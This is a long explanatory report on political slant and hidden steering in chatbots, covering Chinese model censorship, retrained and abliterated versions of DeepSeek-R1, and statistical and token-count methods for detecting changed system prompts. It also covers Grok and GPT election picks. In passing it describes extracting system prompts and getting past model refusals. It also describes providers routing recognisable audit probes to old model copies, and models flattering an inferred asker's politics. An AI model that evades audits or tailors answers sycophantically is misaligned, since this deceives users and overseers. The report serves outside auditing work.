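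Models from outside China also show these differences. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of chatbot answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found both complete refusals and evasive answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that 15 of the 17 chat models answered differently in Chinese and English. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the audience in the developer's home country.

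### Could censored training text explain it?

Chinese models learn from text that people wrote under decades of censorship, so a model could avoid a subject or get it wrong even if no company trained it to. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) provides good evidence that this can happen. It trained simple language tools on either Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, or Chinese Wikipedia. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Although nobody had instructed either tool, the one trained on Baidu Baike classified the headline as negative, while the Wikipedia version and a human reader classified it as positive.

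Text from Chinese state media also reaches foreign models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. Filtered or one-sided Chinese text could therefore help explain why even American models answer differently in Chinese.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of training text from that of deliberate restriction. They reasoned that if training text were the main cause, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on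 these questions, although poor technology or different customers should have affected them too.

Neither comparison rules out training text as a cause of the refusals. A model can apply what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English, so a small gap between the languages does not prove that the text had a small effect. Uncensored Chinese text is plentiful on the less sensitive subjects, so the training-text explanation predicts the same narrowing. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. They point out that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their sample from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. But ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and a single model is weak evidence.

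R1 provides better evidence. When Naseh and colleagues got round its censorship, it gave full answers to 97.9 per cent of the questions it had censored, and these usually compared well with the answers of a version that Perplexity had retrained to answer freely. R1 had evidently learned a good deal about these subjects, so gaps in its training text cannot explain most of its stock statements. It must have learned in training to give them. Training text also cannot explain why QwQ answers differently at home and on Alibaba's website, since the model is the same. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of activity inside both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government.

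Training text is still a plausible cause of the invented facts, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was Japanese, and of some one-sided wording. Open refusals and ready-made statements more likely come from deliberate training and filters. The legal texts and the regulator's reports give companies a motive for these measures, but a chatbot's answers alone can't show whether a company acted because of a rule or went beyond it.

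The law may also explain why R1's restrictions affect users abroad. The Interim Measures cover services in mainland China and do not expressly cover weights downloaded in other countries. But a company that has trained a model to pass the test at home would have to make a second version to offer foreigners an unrestricted model.

### Retrained versions

Because anyone can change open weights, others have made such versions. The American search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to retrain R1 into a model it called R1-1776. R1-1776 never refused or gave a stock statement when Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 questions.

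For 600 of the questions, the researchers had two AI models compare the accuracy of R1-1776's answers with that of answers they had obtained from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. One model judged the original more accurate 58 per cent of the time, and the other 62.5 per cent. R1-1776 claimed, for instance, that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and had helped to write Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, but one of the two models judged both claims false.

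The result gives modest reason for caution about retraining. The judges chose between two answers without counting errors, so either model could have been mostly right. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. In a further test, the original R1's answers were closer than R1-1776's to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in 70 per cent of cases. This shows a bias in R1-1776 only if OpenAI's model is a fair standard.

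Hobbyists use a cheaper method called abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's internal calculations associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. People choose the edited models because they no longer refuse, but according to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script the question is written in survives the edit. The method is based on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so there is no particular reason for it to change a political position that the model states without refusing. A user who takes "uncensored" to mean "neutral" may therefore trust a slanted answer more than before.

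### Compared with Grok

Chinese law openly aims to suppress certain views, such as support for Taiwan's independence, so this is political steering in the sense used here. But anyone can read the prohibitions, the 31 risks and the pass marks, whereas nobody told Grok's users in February 2025 that it would ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

But the public texts do not show what a particular company has done. The keyword lists, test questions, training examples and system prompts remain private. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, but they must keep its trade secrets confidential. The 2025 standard requires a service to publish its limitations and a summary of its models and algorithms. The service must also tell users that repeatedly asking prohibited questions can lead to suspension, but it need not specify which questions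 are prohibited.

The New York Times could test Grok's prompts against one another because xAI had published them. A similar test of a Chinese service would need private text, including keyword lists that companies must update every week. A company could add a name on Monday, and people who asked about it on Tuesday would get a refusal and have no way to tell that the question had worked the week before. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal that change or the stock statements in R1's weights.

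## How can outsiders notice that a chatbot's instructions have changed?

Outsiders can detect a changed instruction by comparing a chatbot's answers, or its prompt, from before and after the change, but they usually have no record from before. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers cannot find out later how a model would have answered a question last week if nobody asked it then. The easiest methods need no earlier record, but they catch only certain kinds of change.

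### Odd answers

Users need no special tools to notice an answer that is obviously strange, and this exposed the May 2025 edit to Grok within hours. This method fails when only the emphasis changes. In an example from *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), a model answered a question about abortion policy under a plain system prompt and under one that told it to let the values of a conservative Christian community influence its answers without mentioning faith. Both answers read as reasonable, but the first listed points of agreement and dispute, while the second called for protecting the most vulnerable and for making abortion rarer through support for mothers.

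Odd answers can also have innocent causes, since answers vary by chance, the app may be drawing on what it remembers about the user, and software breaks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. A slight political tilt could easily go unnoticed too.

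### Traces and recited prompts

Where a product shows the model's reasoning trace, outsiders can open it with one click. A trace can contain the instruction itself, as with Grok in February 2025, or show an unexpected step, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. But some services hide the trace, including two that Chauvin and colleagues found running OpenAI's open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1's trace was empty on the questions it censored. A model can also follow an instruction without mentioning it in the trace, so a trace with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that there is no instruction. A suspicious trace can mislead too, because the model may have inferred a rule that doesn't exist. The evidence is stronger when the same phrase appears in traces for unrelated questions.

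Outsiders can also try to extract the prompt, either by asking the chatbot for it or by making indirect requests that lead the model to repeat its input. When this works, it reveals the exact wording of the instructions, which no study of the chatbot's answers can do. It misses anything outside the text the model receives, including training and output filters, as well as instructions that the company loads only for some users or only when search is on. The model can also make up a convincing but false prompt.

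The simplest way to check an extracted prompt is to extract it again in fresh conversations. If the model is copying from its input, the wording tends to stay the same, while an invented prompt usually changes each time. Matching copies do not prove that the prompt is current, since the model may have found an old one on the web or learned it in training. Turning off search rules out the first possibility. A further check is for other people to extract the prompt from their own accounts without having seen the first copy. If they get a different text, the company may be running several versions at once.

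The extracted text should also match the chatbot's behaviour, preferably behaviour that nobody had noticed when the text came out. The instruction that Tufekci obtained from Grok explained replies that people had already seen. A harder test is to run the same model through the API with the extracted text as its system prompt, then remove the suspect line. If the odd answers appear only when the line is present, the line can at least cause them. Failure to reproduce them is less informative, because the API can behave differently from the consumer app even with the same prompt. Confirmation from the developer settles the wording. Without it, a bill for more input tokens than the user sent is only weak evidence that hidden text exists.

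### Dated versions of a published prompt

When a company publishes its system prompt on a site such as GitHub, which keeps every earlier version, a program can list the lines that changed between two dates. This catches edits too small for users to notice. Researchers can also rerun a chatbot with the saved prompts, as the New York Times did with Grok.

Comparing versions of the published prompt file misses whatever the company leaves out of it, such as the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Metaxa and Engler describe the industry's disclosure of prompt changes as inconsistent, so an unchanged file is weak evidence that the chatbot's instructions are unchanged. A changed file can also mislead readers, because they tend to blame the new line for everything that happens next. The file's date shows only when it was published, and the edit may have gone live earlier.

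### The same questions, asked again

Repeating a fixed set of questions takes the most work, but it is the only one of these methods that can catch a subtle change whose wording no outsider has seen. A chatbot rarely answers twice in the same words, so a different answer alone doesn't show that its instructions have changed. Kröger and Barkett, of Columbia University, address this with Prompt Detective, a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to find out whether a service was using a particular system prompt, such as one it had copied without permission. Kröger and Barkett use it to compare a chatbot's answers from two dates.

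The test starts with a few open questions on a subject. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, such as what role government should play in addressing economic inequality. The auditor asks each question several times, keeps the answers as a baseline, and later asks the same questions the same number of times.

Next, a separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the embeddings from the first date into one list, $\mu_1$, and those from the second date into another, $\mu_2$. The cosine similarity measures how closely the two averages agree:

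$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the averages are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

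Whether 0.96 is low depends on how much the chatbot's answers vary anyway, which a permutation test measures. For each question, the program pools the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of equal size and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. If nothing has changed, the similarity between the two dates should be typical of the random splits.

The p-value is the share of random deals whose similarity is no higher than the real one. If the real similarity is 0.96 and 12 deals out of 1,000 score 0.96 or less, the p-value is 0.012. This means that an unchanged chatbot would show a gap at least this large about 12 times in 1,000, not that there is a 98.8 per cent chance that someone has edited the prompt. Kröger and Barkett report a change when the p-value is below 0.05.

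### How well the test works

To try out the test, Kröger and Barkett wrote pairs of system prompts and compared each pair's answers. In most pairs, the second prompt added a bias. In the rest, the two prompts were identical, so any alarm would be a false one. One experiment gave the model a religious outlook. Another told it to secretly sympathise with a political controversy or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing. Its questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theory. The last experiment used xAI's published system prompt for Grok 4 and a copy edited by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

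| Experiment | Model | Changed pairs detected | Unchanged pairs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Hidden sympathy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Hidden sympathy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Hidden sympathy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
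| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Across all the experiments, the test caught 444 of 454 changed pairs and raised 5 false alarms on 196 unchanged ones, a rate of 2.6 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent that the threshold allows. The hidden-sympathy results are the most relevant to political steering, because a user would have struggled to spot those biases by reading the answers.

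The perfect score on Grok shows only that the test can detect one particular edit repeatedly, because all 37 changed pairs used the same one. That edit was also substantial, adding an instruction to prioritise traditional values and rewording four others along the same lines. There were only 13 unchanged pairs, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on that many pairs about half the time (0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51). The baseline that Kröger and Barkett call neutral included xAI's lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims, so the experiment measured a move away from xAI's prompt, whatever its political leaning. They could not test the real edit of May 2025 because xAI never released it.

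The first limitation they list is oversensitivity. Levin and colleagues had found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. The experiments also covered only a few topics and only changes to system prompts, leaving out retraining and search. The method could also miss narrow instructions. The five questions for Grok covered topics such as pandemic rules, history lessons and prayer in schools, and the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump might have barely changed any of those answers. An auditor can reliably catch a narrow edit only if they were already asking about its subject before it was made.

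### Fifty topics a day

Testing more topics produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 50 topics every day and none of them changes. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the auditor should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, or more than 900 a year. If the tests are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 92 per cent of days. Nobody could investigate them all, so a real edit would go unnoticed.

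The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days.

A threshold this low needs more permutations. With 100, the p-value can only move in steps of 0.01, so a result of zero is poor evidence that the true value is below 0.001. A topic whose true p-value is 0.01 would score zero in 37 per cent of such runs. With 10,000 permutations, a p-value of 0.001 means that ten of them gave a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the estimate is much steadier.

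Running more permutations takes only computing time, but the auditor also needs enough answers to shuffle. With one answer to each of five questions per date, there are only 32 ways to deal the answers between the two dates. Swapping the dates doesn't change the similarity, so the true p-value can't be lower than 2 in 32, or about 0.06, and the test could not flag a change even at a threshold of 0.05. Two answers to each question per date allow 7,776 deals. The stricter threshold also makes small changes easier to miss, and the auditor can offset this only by collecting more answers.

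Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers differ. Control questions on non-political subjects help narrow down the reason. If answers about cooking and chemistry shift on the same day as answers about immigration, a new model or a general change of style is the more likely cause. If only the immigration answers shift, an instruction, filter or training change aimed at that subject becomes more plausible. Finding out which side the change favored requires reading the answers or having them rated, and none of these steps reveals the motive.

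### Four months of the 2024 election

The fullest example of sustained monitoring is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Kulp (2025) reported in Fortune that they collected more than 16 million answers. The team spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, which had no say in the design.

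The questions came in three types. Some should get the same answer whatever happens in the campaign, such as how the election process works. Others, such as which candidate voters trust on an issue, should get answers that change with events. The remaining 32 were controls from standard tests of arithmetic, medicine and general knowledge. Eight of the models could not search the web, so news could not explain a change in their answers. Cen and colleagues turned the answers into embeddings and plotted how far each day's answer was from the average for that question.

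The plots contained sudden steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with a new version of that model. The other two have no known explanation. On 3 September several Claude and GPT models shifted together, mostly on predictions and exit polls, while Gemini did not. Competitors rarely change their products on the same day, so the team's own software might have caused the shift. The Perplexity model in the study also changed that day, and the team may have edited its querying program as a result, though this is speculation.

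The September step also shows that a detectable change can make little difference to users. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying that accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it apologised and declined to predict. The wording had changed consistently enough to be detected statistically, but a voter would have learned the same thing from either answer.

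Other variation had no visible cause. For the offline models, the team set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. These models' answers still fluctuated, especially Gemini 1.0 Pro's. An auditor who assumes that temperature zero removes all randomness can therefore mistake random variation for a change in instructions. The study's budget also limited answers to 128 tokens, which could hide real changes. Some models with web search used up the limit restating the question, so their answers looked stable because they had barely begun.

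The main limitation of Cen and colleagues' study for detecting hidden instructions is that they used APIs and supplied their own system prompt, which asked for answers of 100 words or fewer. They could detect changes to a model or to safeguards that apply to API requests, but not edits to a consumer app's prompt. They considered testing the apps but decided against it because the number of messages was limited and past chats affected new answers. Avoiding that effect would have required new accounts every day.

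### Cheap alarms

Most monitoring projects cannot afford large-scale testing. DailyBench, which ran a general test on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a much cheaper method, which sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Retraining usually changes all of a model's weights, so it tends to change these probabilities even for a meaningless request. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

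Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked xAI and three other providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

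Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on one large gateway returned the probabilities of possible next tokens. Their method works without these probabilities by using inputs on which two tokens are tied for first place. The model divides each token's score by a setting called temperature before comparing them, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. If two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises one score by 0.05, then at a temperature of 0.01 the odds go from even to about 148 to 1. A reply that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always gives the same one. The team monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a completely different one.

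Both papers cite the Grok edits of 2025 as a reason for monitoring, but neither method would have caught them unless the edited prompt also applied to API requests. Where the methods do apply, auditors can best use them to decide when to run the political questions, because the methods cost cents and the questions are expensive to run.

Providers can also defeat such checks. An hourly request consisting of "x" is easy to recognise, and a provider could route it to an old copy of the model. For that reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires test questions to look like ordinary traffic. Providers could also recognise questions from a published political list. Auditors can keep some questions secret, but then other researchers can't repeat the full test until the auditors release them.

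### Monitoring in 2026

Several groups now ask chatbots the same political questions on a schedule. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks models about hundreds of social topics every week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 began refusing more requests about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to its earlier refusal rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler say that such timing may reflect company policy but cannot prove it, and with so many topics, some shifts will coincide with news by chance.

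*Changing Tunes* followed 200 political questions for 36 weeks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when new versions came out. This suggests retraining more than instruction edits between releases. Trakkr (2026) publishes an index of six models' political positions and released all 4,392 raw answers with its June edition. Trakkr uses its own method to assess the models, but others can check the scores against the raw answers and compare later answers with them.

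A project at Princeton University comes closest to testing what users see. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how volunteers in five American states installed a browser extension that asked questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The study had 160 participants before the November midterm elections and 167 about a week after. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. The repeated answers showed how much ChatGPT varies by chance, and memory shifted the political slant of answers by more than that. An auditor who leaves memory on could therefore mistake its effect for a change in the chatbot's instructions.

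Before the vote, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards it did so in 34 of 616, equally often with memory on and off. It also stopped citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that had appeared in 78 per cent of the earlier answers. The increase in recommendations is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the question also changed, from "who should I vote for" to "who should I have voted for". OpenAI may have removed a safeguard after polling day, or the safeguard may never have covered questions in the past tense. Asking about an earlier election in the past tense, before and after the vote, would have helped to show which.

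Whether the API is an adequate substitute is still disputed. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected to a study of seven chatbots' election answers because part of the study used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit behind the study replied that it had found similar results when it compared Claude's API and web answers. It described that comparison as internal, so the reply is hard to assess.

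How often outsiders query a chatbot matters as much as the route they use. The May 2025 edit to Grok was live for perhaps 12 hours at most. A weekly query would have had a 7 per cent chance of falling within a 12-hour period, and a daily query a 50 per cent chance. Hourly queries would have been certain to hit it, but would have required 168 times as many queries as weekly checks.

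## Can outsiders tell which part of the system causes a slant?

A monitor can record when a chatbot's answers shifted and by how much, but the cause could lie in the training, the system prompt, the search rules or a program that adjusts the model's choice of words. Camargo calls the difficulty of telling these apart the "Inference Attribution Problem" and proves that nobody can solve it from the answers alone. Outsiders can still narrow down the cause if they have other information, such as how the answers change when they switch off part of the system.

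### A proof that answers are not enough

Camargo shows that a program at the output stage can make a model give exactly any chosen mix of the answers it could give, including answers it gives very rarely. A differently trained model could give the same mix without the program, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which system produced them.

In symbols, let $P(w)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a token $w$ after some fixed text, and let $Q(w)$ be the probability that the differently trained model gives it. The proof needs one condition:

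$$Q(w) > 0 \Rightarrow P(w) > 0$$

This means that the original model must give at least some chance to every token the other model might choose. The output-stage program adds an amount $\lambda s(w)$ to each token's score, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Since the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, adding to a score multiplies the probability. The system then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Now choose

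$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

and the multiplication gives

$$P(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)} = P(w) \cdot \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

The values of $Q$ already sum to 1, so rescaling changes nothing and the adjusted model matches the other one exactly. Making the adjustment at every token makes the models match on whole answers too.

For an invented example, suppose a chatbot can answer only "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether the city should tax empty homes. The original model says yes 80 per cent of the time, and a retrained one says yes 40 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the output-stage program needs these values:

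| Answer | Original model | Added to the score | Effect on the probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | −0.69 | × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No | 0.2 | +1.10 | × 3 | 0.6 |

If a researcher asked both systems the question 10,000 times, they would measure the 40 per cent precisely but still not know which system the company had retrained.

The condition is easy to meet, because the standard formula gives every token at least a tiny probability. The adjustment is much harder to build. To imitate a retrained model on every question, the program would need the right value of $s$ after every possible text, so it would have to contain about as much information as the retrained model. A company could get those values by running the retrained model alongside the original, but then it could just use the retrained model. The proof rules out certainty, but some explanations can still be much more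 likely than others. For example, if an answer disappears halfway through, an output filter probably removed it.

### Information beyond the answers

Camargo's result applies to people who can see only the chatbot's answers. It does not hold if they can also see token probabilities, measure response times, run controlled comparisons or look inside the system.

The most useful comparisons change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. The New York Times did this when it swapped Grok's system prompts, and researchers do it when they run open-weight Chinese models on their own computers without the company's prompt and filters. If the same weights give different answers in two settings, the difference must come from something outside the weights. Such comparisons are possible only if a company publishes its weights or lets users switch parts off, and users have to trust that the switch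 works as labeled.

Inside access is the best way to identify the cause of a slant, because an inspector can read the instructions, filter settings and training records directly. Even then, the cause can be hard to isolate because parts of the system interact. If a slant disappears when a researcher turns off web search, the search engine may have supplied slanted pages, or the model may have sent slanted queries to a neutral search engine. Turning off search removes both possible causes, so this test can't distinguish between them.

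### Grok and GPT choose candidates

A study of the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States shows how much such a switch can reveal. Convovo, a research and design studio for conversational AI led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through the API whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Each request ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Convovo published the results on its website, and the technology news site TechCrunch reported them on 24 October, ten days before the vote.

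Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. These percentages count only answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, according to Antipov's *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (2026). The models agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races, but this follows almost entirely from the percentages above. If Grok picks Democrats 8 per cent of the time and GPT picks Republicans 3 per cent, they can agree in at most 11 per cent of races.

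The results from safe seats are more informative because they show that neither model was simply naming the likely winner. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

Both models could search the web. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also searched more for Democratic candidates and sometimes ran no searches on their Republican opponents, while Grok more often looked up both. Posts or pages from X appeared in 41 per cent of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios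 and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as accusations of sexual harassment or Nazi sympathies. That pattern would fit poorly with an instruction to always favour Republicans, and better with a preference for certain subjects or sources.

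### The same question with search off

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh then ran 30 of the races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names.

| Model | Picked the Democrat | Picked the Republican | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already" and that its lean is "in the weights". He said that the search terms and sources determine the result for Grok.

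The sample is small but large enough to show that GPT's lean does not depend on search. If each pick had been a coin toss, the chance of at least 24 Democrats in 25 picks would have been less than one in a million. If the 30 races were a fair sample, GPT's true share of Democratic picks without search is probably between 80 and 100 per cent.

Parikh's further conclusion that the slant comes from the weights is less secure. Turning off search shows that the slant doesn't depend on search results, but hidden instructions or adjustments at the output stage could still cause it. The weights are the most ordinary explanation, especially since many earlier tests found a left lean in OpenAI's models. Camargo's proof shows why collecting more answers, even 30,000, could not confirm that explanation.

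Grok's result is harder to interpret. Without search, it mostly declined to choose. Its three picks were all Democrats, but that would happen by chance one time in eight, so they are almost no evidence of which party it favours without search. The refusals could still be hiding a preference for Republicans. Grok may also have declined because it had too little information about the candidates once it could not look them up. Measuring the effect of turning search off would require Grok's refusal rate with search on, and the 92 per cent figure excludes refusals.

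The test also changed two things at once, since Parikh supplied the names only when search was off. He had a good reason, because a model can't choose between people it can't identify. But a control with names supplied and search on would have separated the effects of the two changes.

Older evidence gives some support to the idea that Grok's Republican picks do not come from a long-standing preference in its training. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. In November that year, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket for a sample Virginia ballot, based on a few screenshots and the site's own test. Both reports concern earlier versions of Grok, and xAI could have changed the weights, the search rules or the instructions since then.

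Parikh suspected that both models searched for reasons to justify leans they already had. If that is true of Grok, its search pattern isn't a full explanation, because we would still need to know why it chose those queries. A useful next test would swap the queries and sources between Grok and GPT. If the picks changed with the sources, the material would mostly explain them, but if they stayed the same, the cause would be how each model handles what it reads.

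### What 1,240 extra tokens can reveal

Convovo also noticed that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh said these were potentially "hidden instructions".

Researchers can find such text because providers charge by the token and report how many tokens they counted. Suppose a researcher sends a message of 30 tokens and the provider counts 1,270 input tokens. The researcher then sends a message of 130 tokens, and the provider counts 1,370. The surplus is 1,240 both times:

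$$1{,}270 - 30 = 1{,}370 - 130 = 1{,}240$$

A surplus that stays the same whatever the user writes suggests a fixed block of text, perhaps 900 words long in this case. Search results probably don't explain it, because their length should vary from race to race. But a fixed surcharge on the bill would produce the same surplus, so the count alone doesn't prove the text exists.

The number doesn't show what the text contains, because an instruction to distrust the media and a description of a calculator could have the same length. Repeating the count can still help detect changes. If the surplus rises from 1,240 to 1,265 overnight, someone has probably added a sentence. But replacing "progressive" with "conservative" might leave the total unchanged.

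Tool descriptions are the most obvious innocent explanation. A model that can search the web normally receives text listing each tool's name, purpose and accepted settings, and a few such descriptions can easily fill 1,240 tokens. Those tokens could also include the date, formatting marks or general safety rules. By the definition used here, directions for using a tool are hidden instructions if they shape the answer, so Parikh's term may be accurate even if nobody at xAI wrote anything political.

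Tool descriptions can also have political effects. If the text offers Grok a tool for searching X, that could help explain why X appeared so often among its sources. But xAI has put politically loaded lines in Grok's prompt before, and such a line would take up only a small part of 1,240 tokens. The token count is consistent with both tool descriptions and political instructions, though tool descriptions probably make up most of the text.

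A researcher could narrow this down by turning off search. If the surplus then fell from 1,240 to 200, most of the text would probably concern search. That explanation would look much weaker if the surplus did not change. xAI could settle the matter by publishing the text, but it did not respond to TechCrunch in time for the report.

Token counts cannot rule out steering by the developer either, because post-training and output-stage adjustments add no input tokens. A company might also leave its own instructions out of the billed token count. If GPT's requests showed no extra input tokens, a long hidden prompt would be less likely, but this would not show that the slant comes from the model's weights.

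### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied, "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions." It pointed out that the researchers had explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell users how to vote. Convovo's test supports this, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused the same question.

The objection is right that the 97 per cent is not the share of ChatGPT users who would get a Democratic recommendation. In the Princeton study of volunteers' own accounts, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate before the election. But the objection doesn't show that ChatGPT has no lean, because a refusal can hide a preference without removing it. Parikh later got past the refusals in both apps with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his API results.

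He also argued that the lean could affect less direct conversations, such as one about which issues matter most in an election. This is plausible because the models looked up different issues, but his study did not test it. The API also matters outside research because other companies build products on it, and their users may not have the safeguards that OpenAI puts in ChatGPT.

### The asker a model infers

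Even a test that isolates the right part of the system can mislead if the model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Kulp had earlier reported that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed models' answers during the 2024 election, to varying degrees. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked whether this also happens when the asker states no identity, as in most tests of political slant.

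Researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the larger Pew set, so they could measure which party's answers each model came closer to. They then began each of the 500 most partisan questions with a single added sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

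| Stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the result for no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, all six models went from being closer to Democrats on most questions to being closer to Republicans on most. On the Political Compass Test, where scores run from −2 on the left to +2 on the right, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o also moved right, from −1.12 to −0.50, but stayed on the left.

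The conservative sentence moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one, by Törnberg and Schimmel's distance measure. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because a model whose answers already align with Democrats' on three quarters of the questions has much more room to move right than left.

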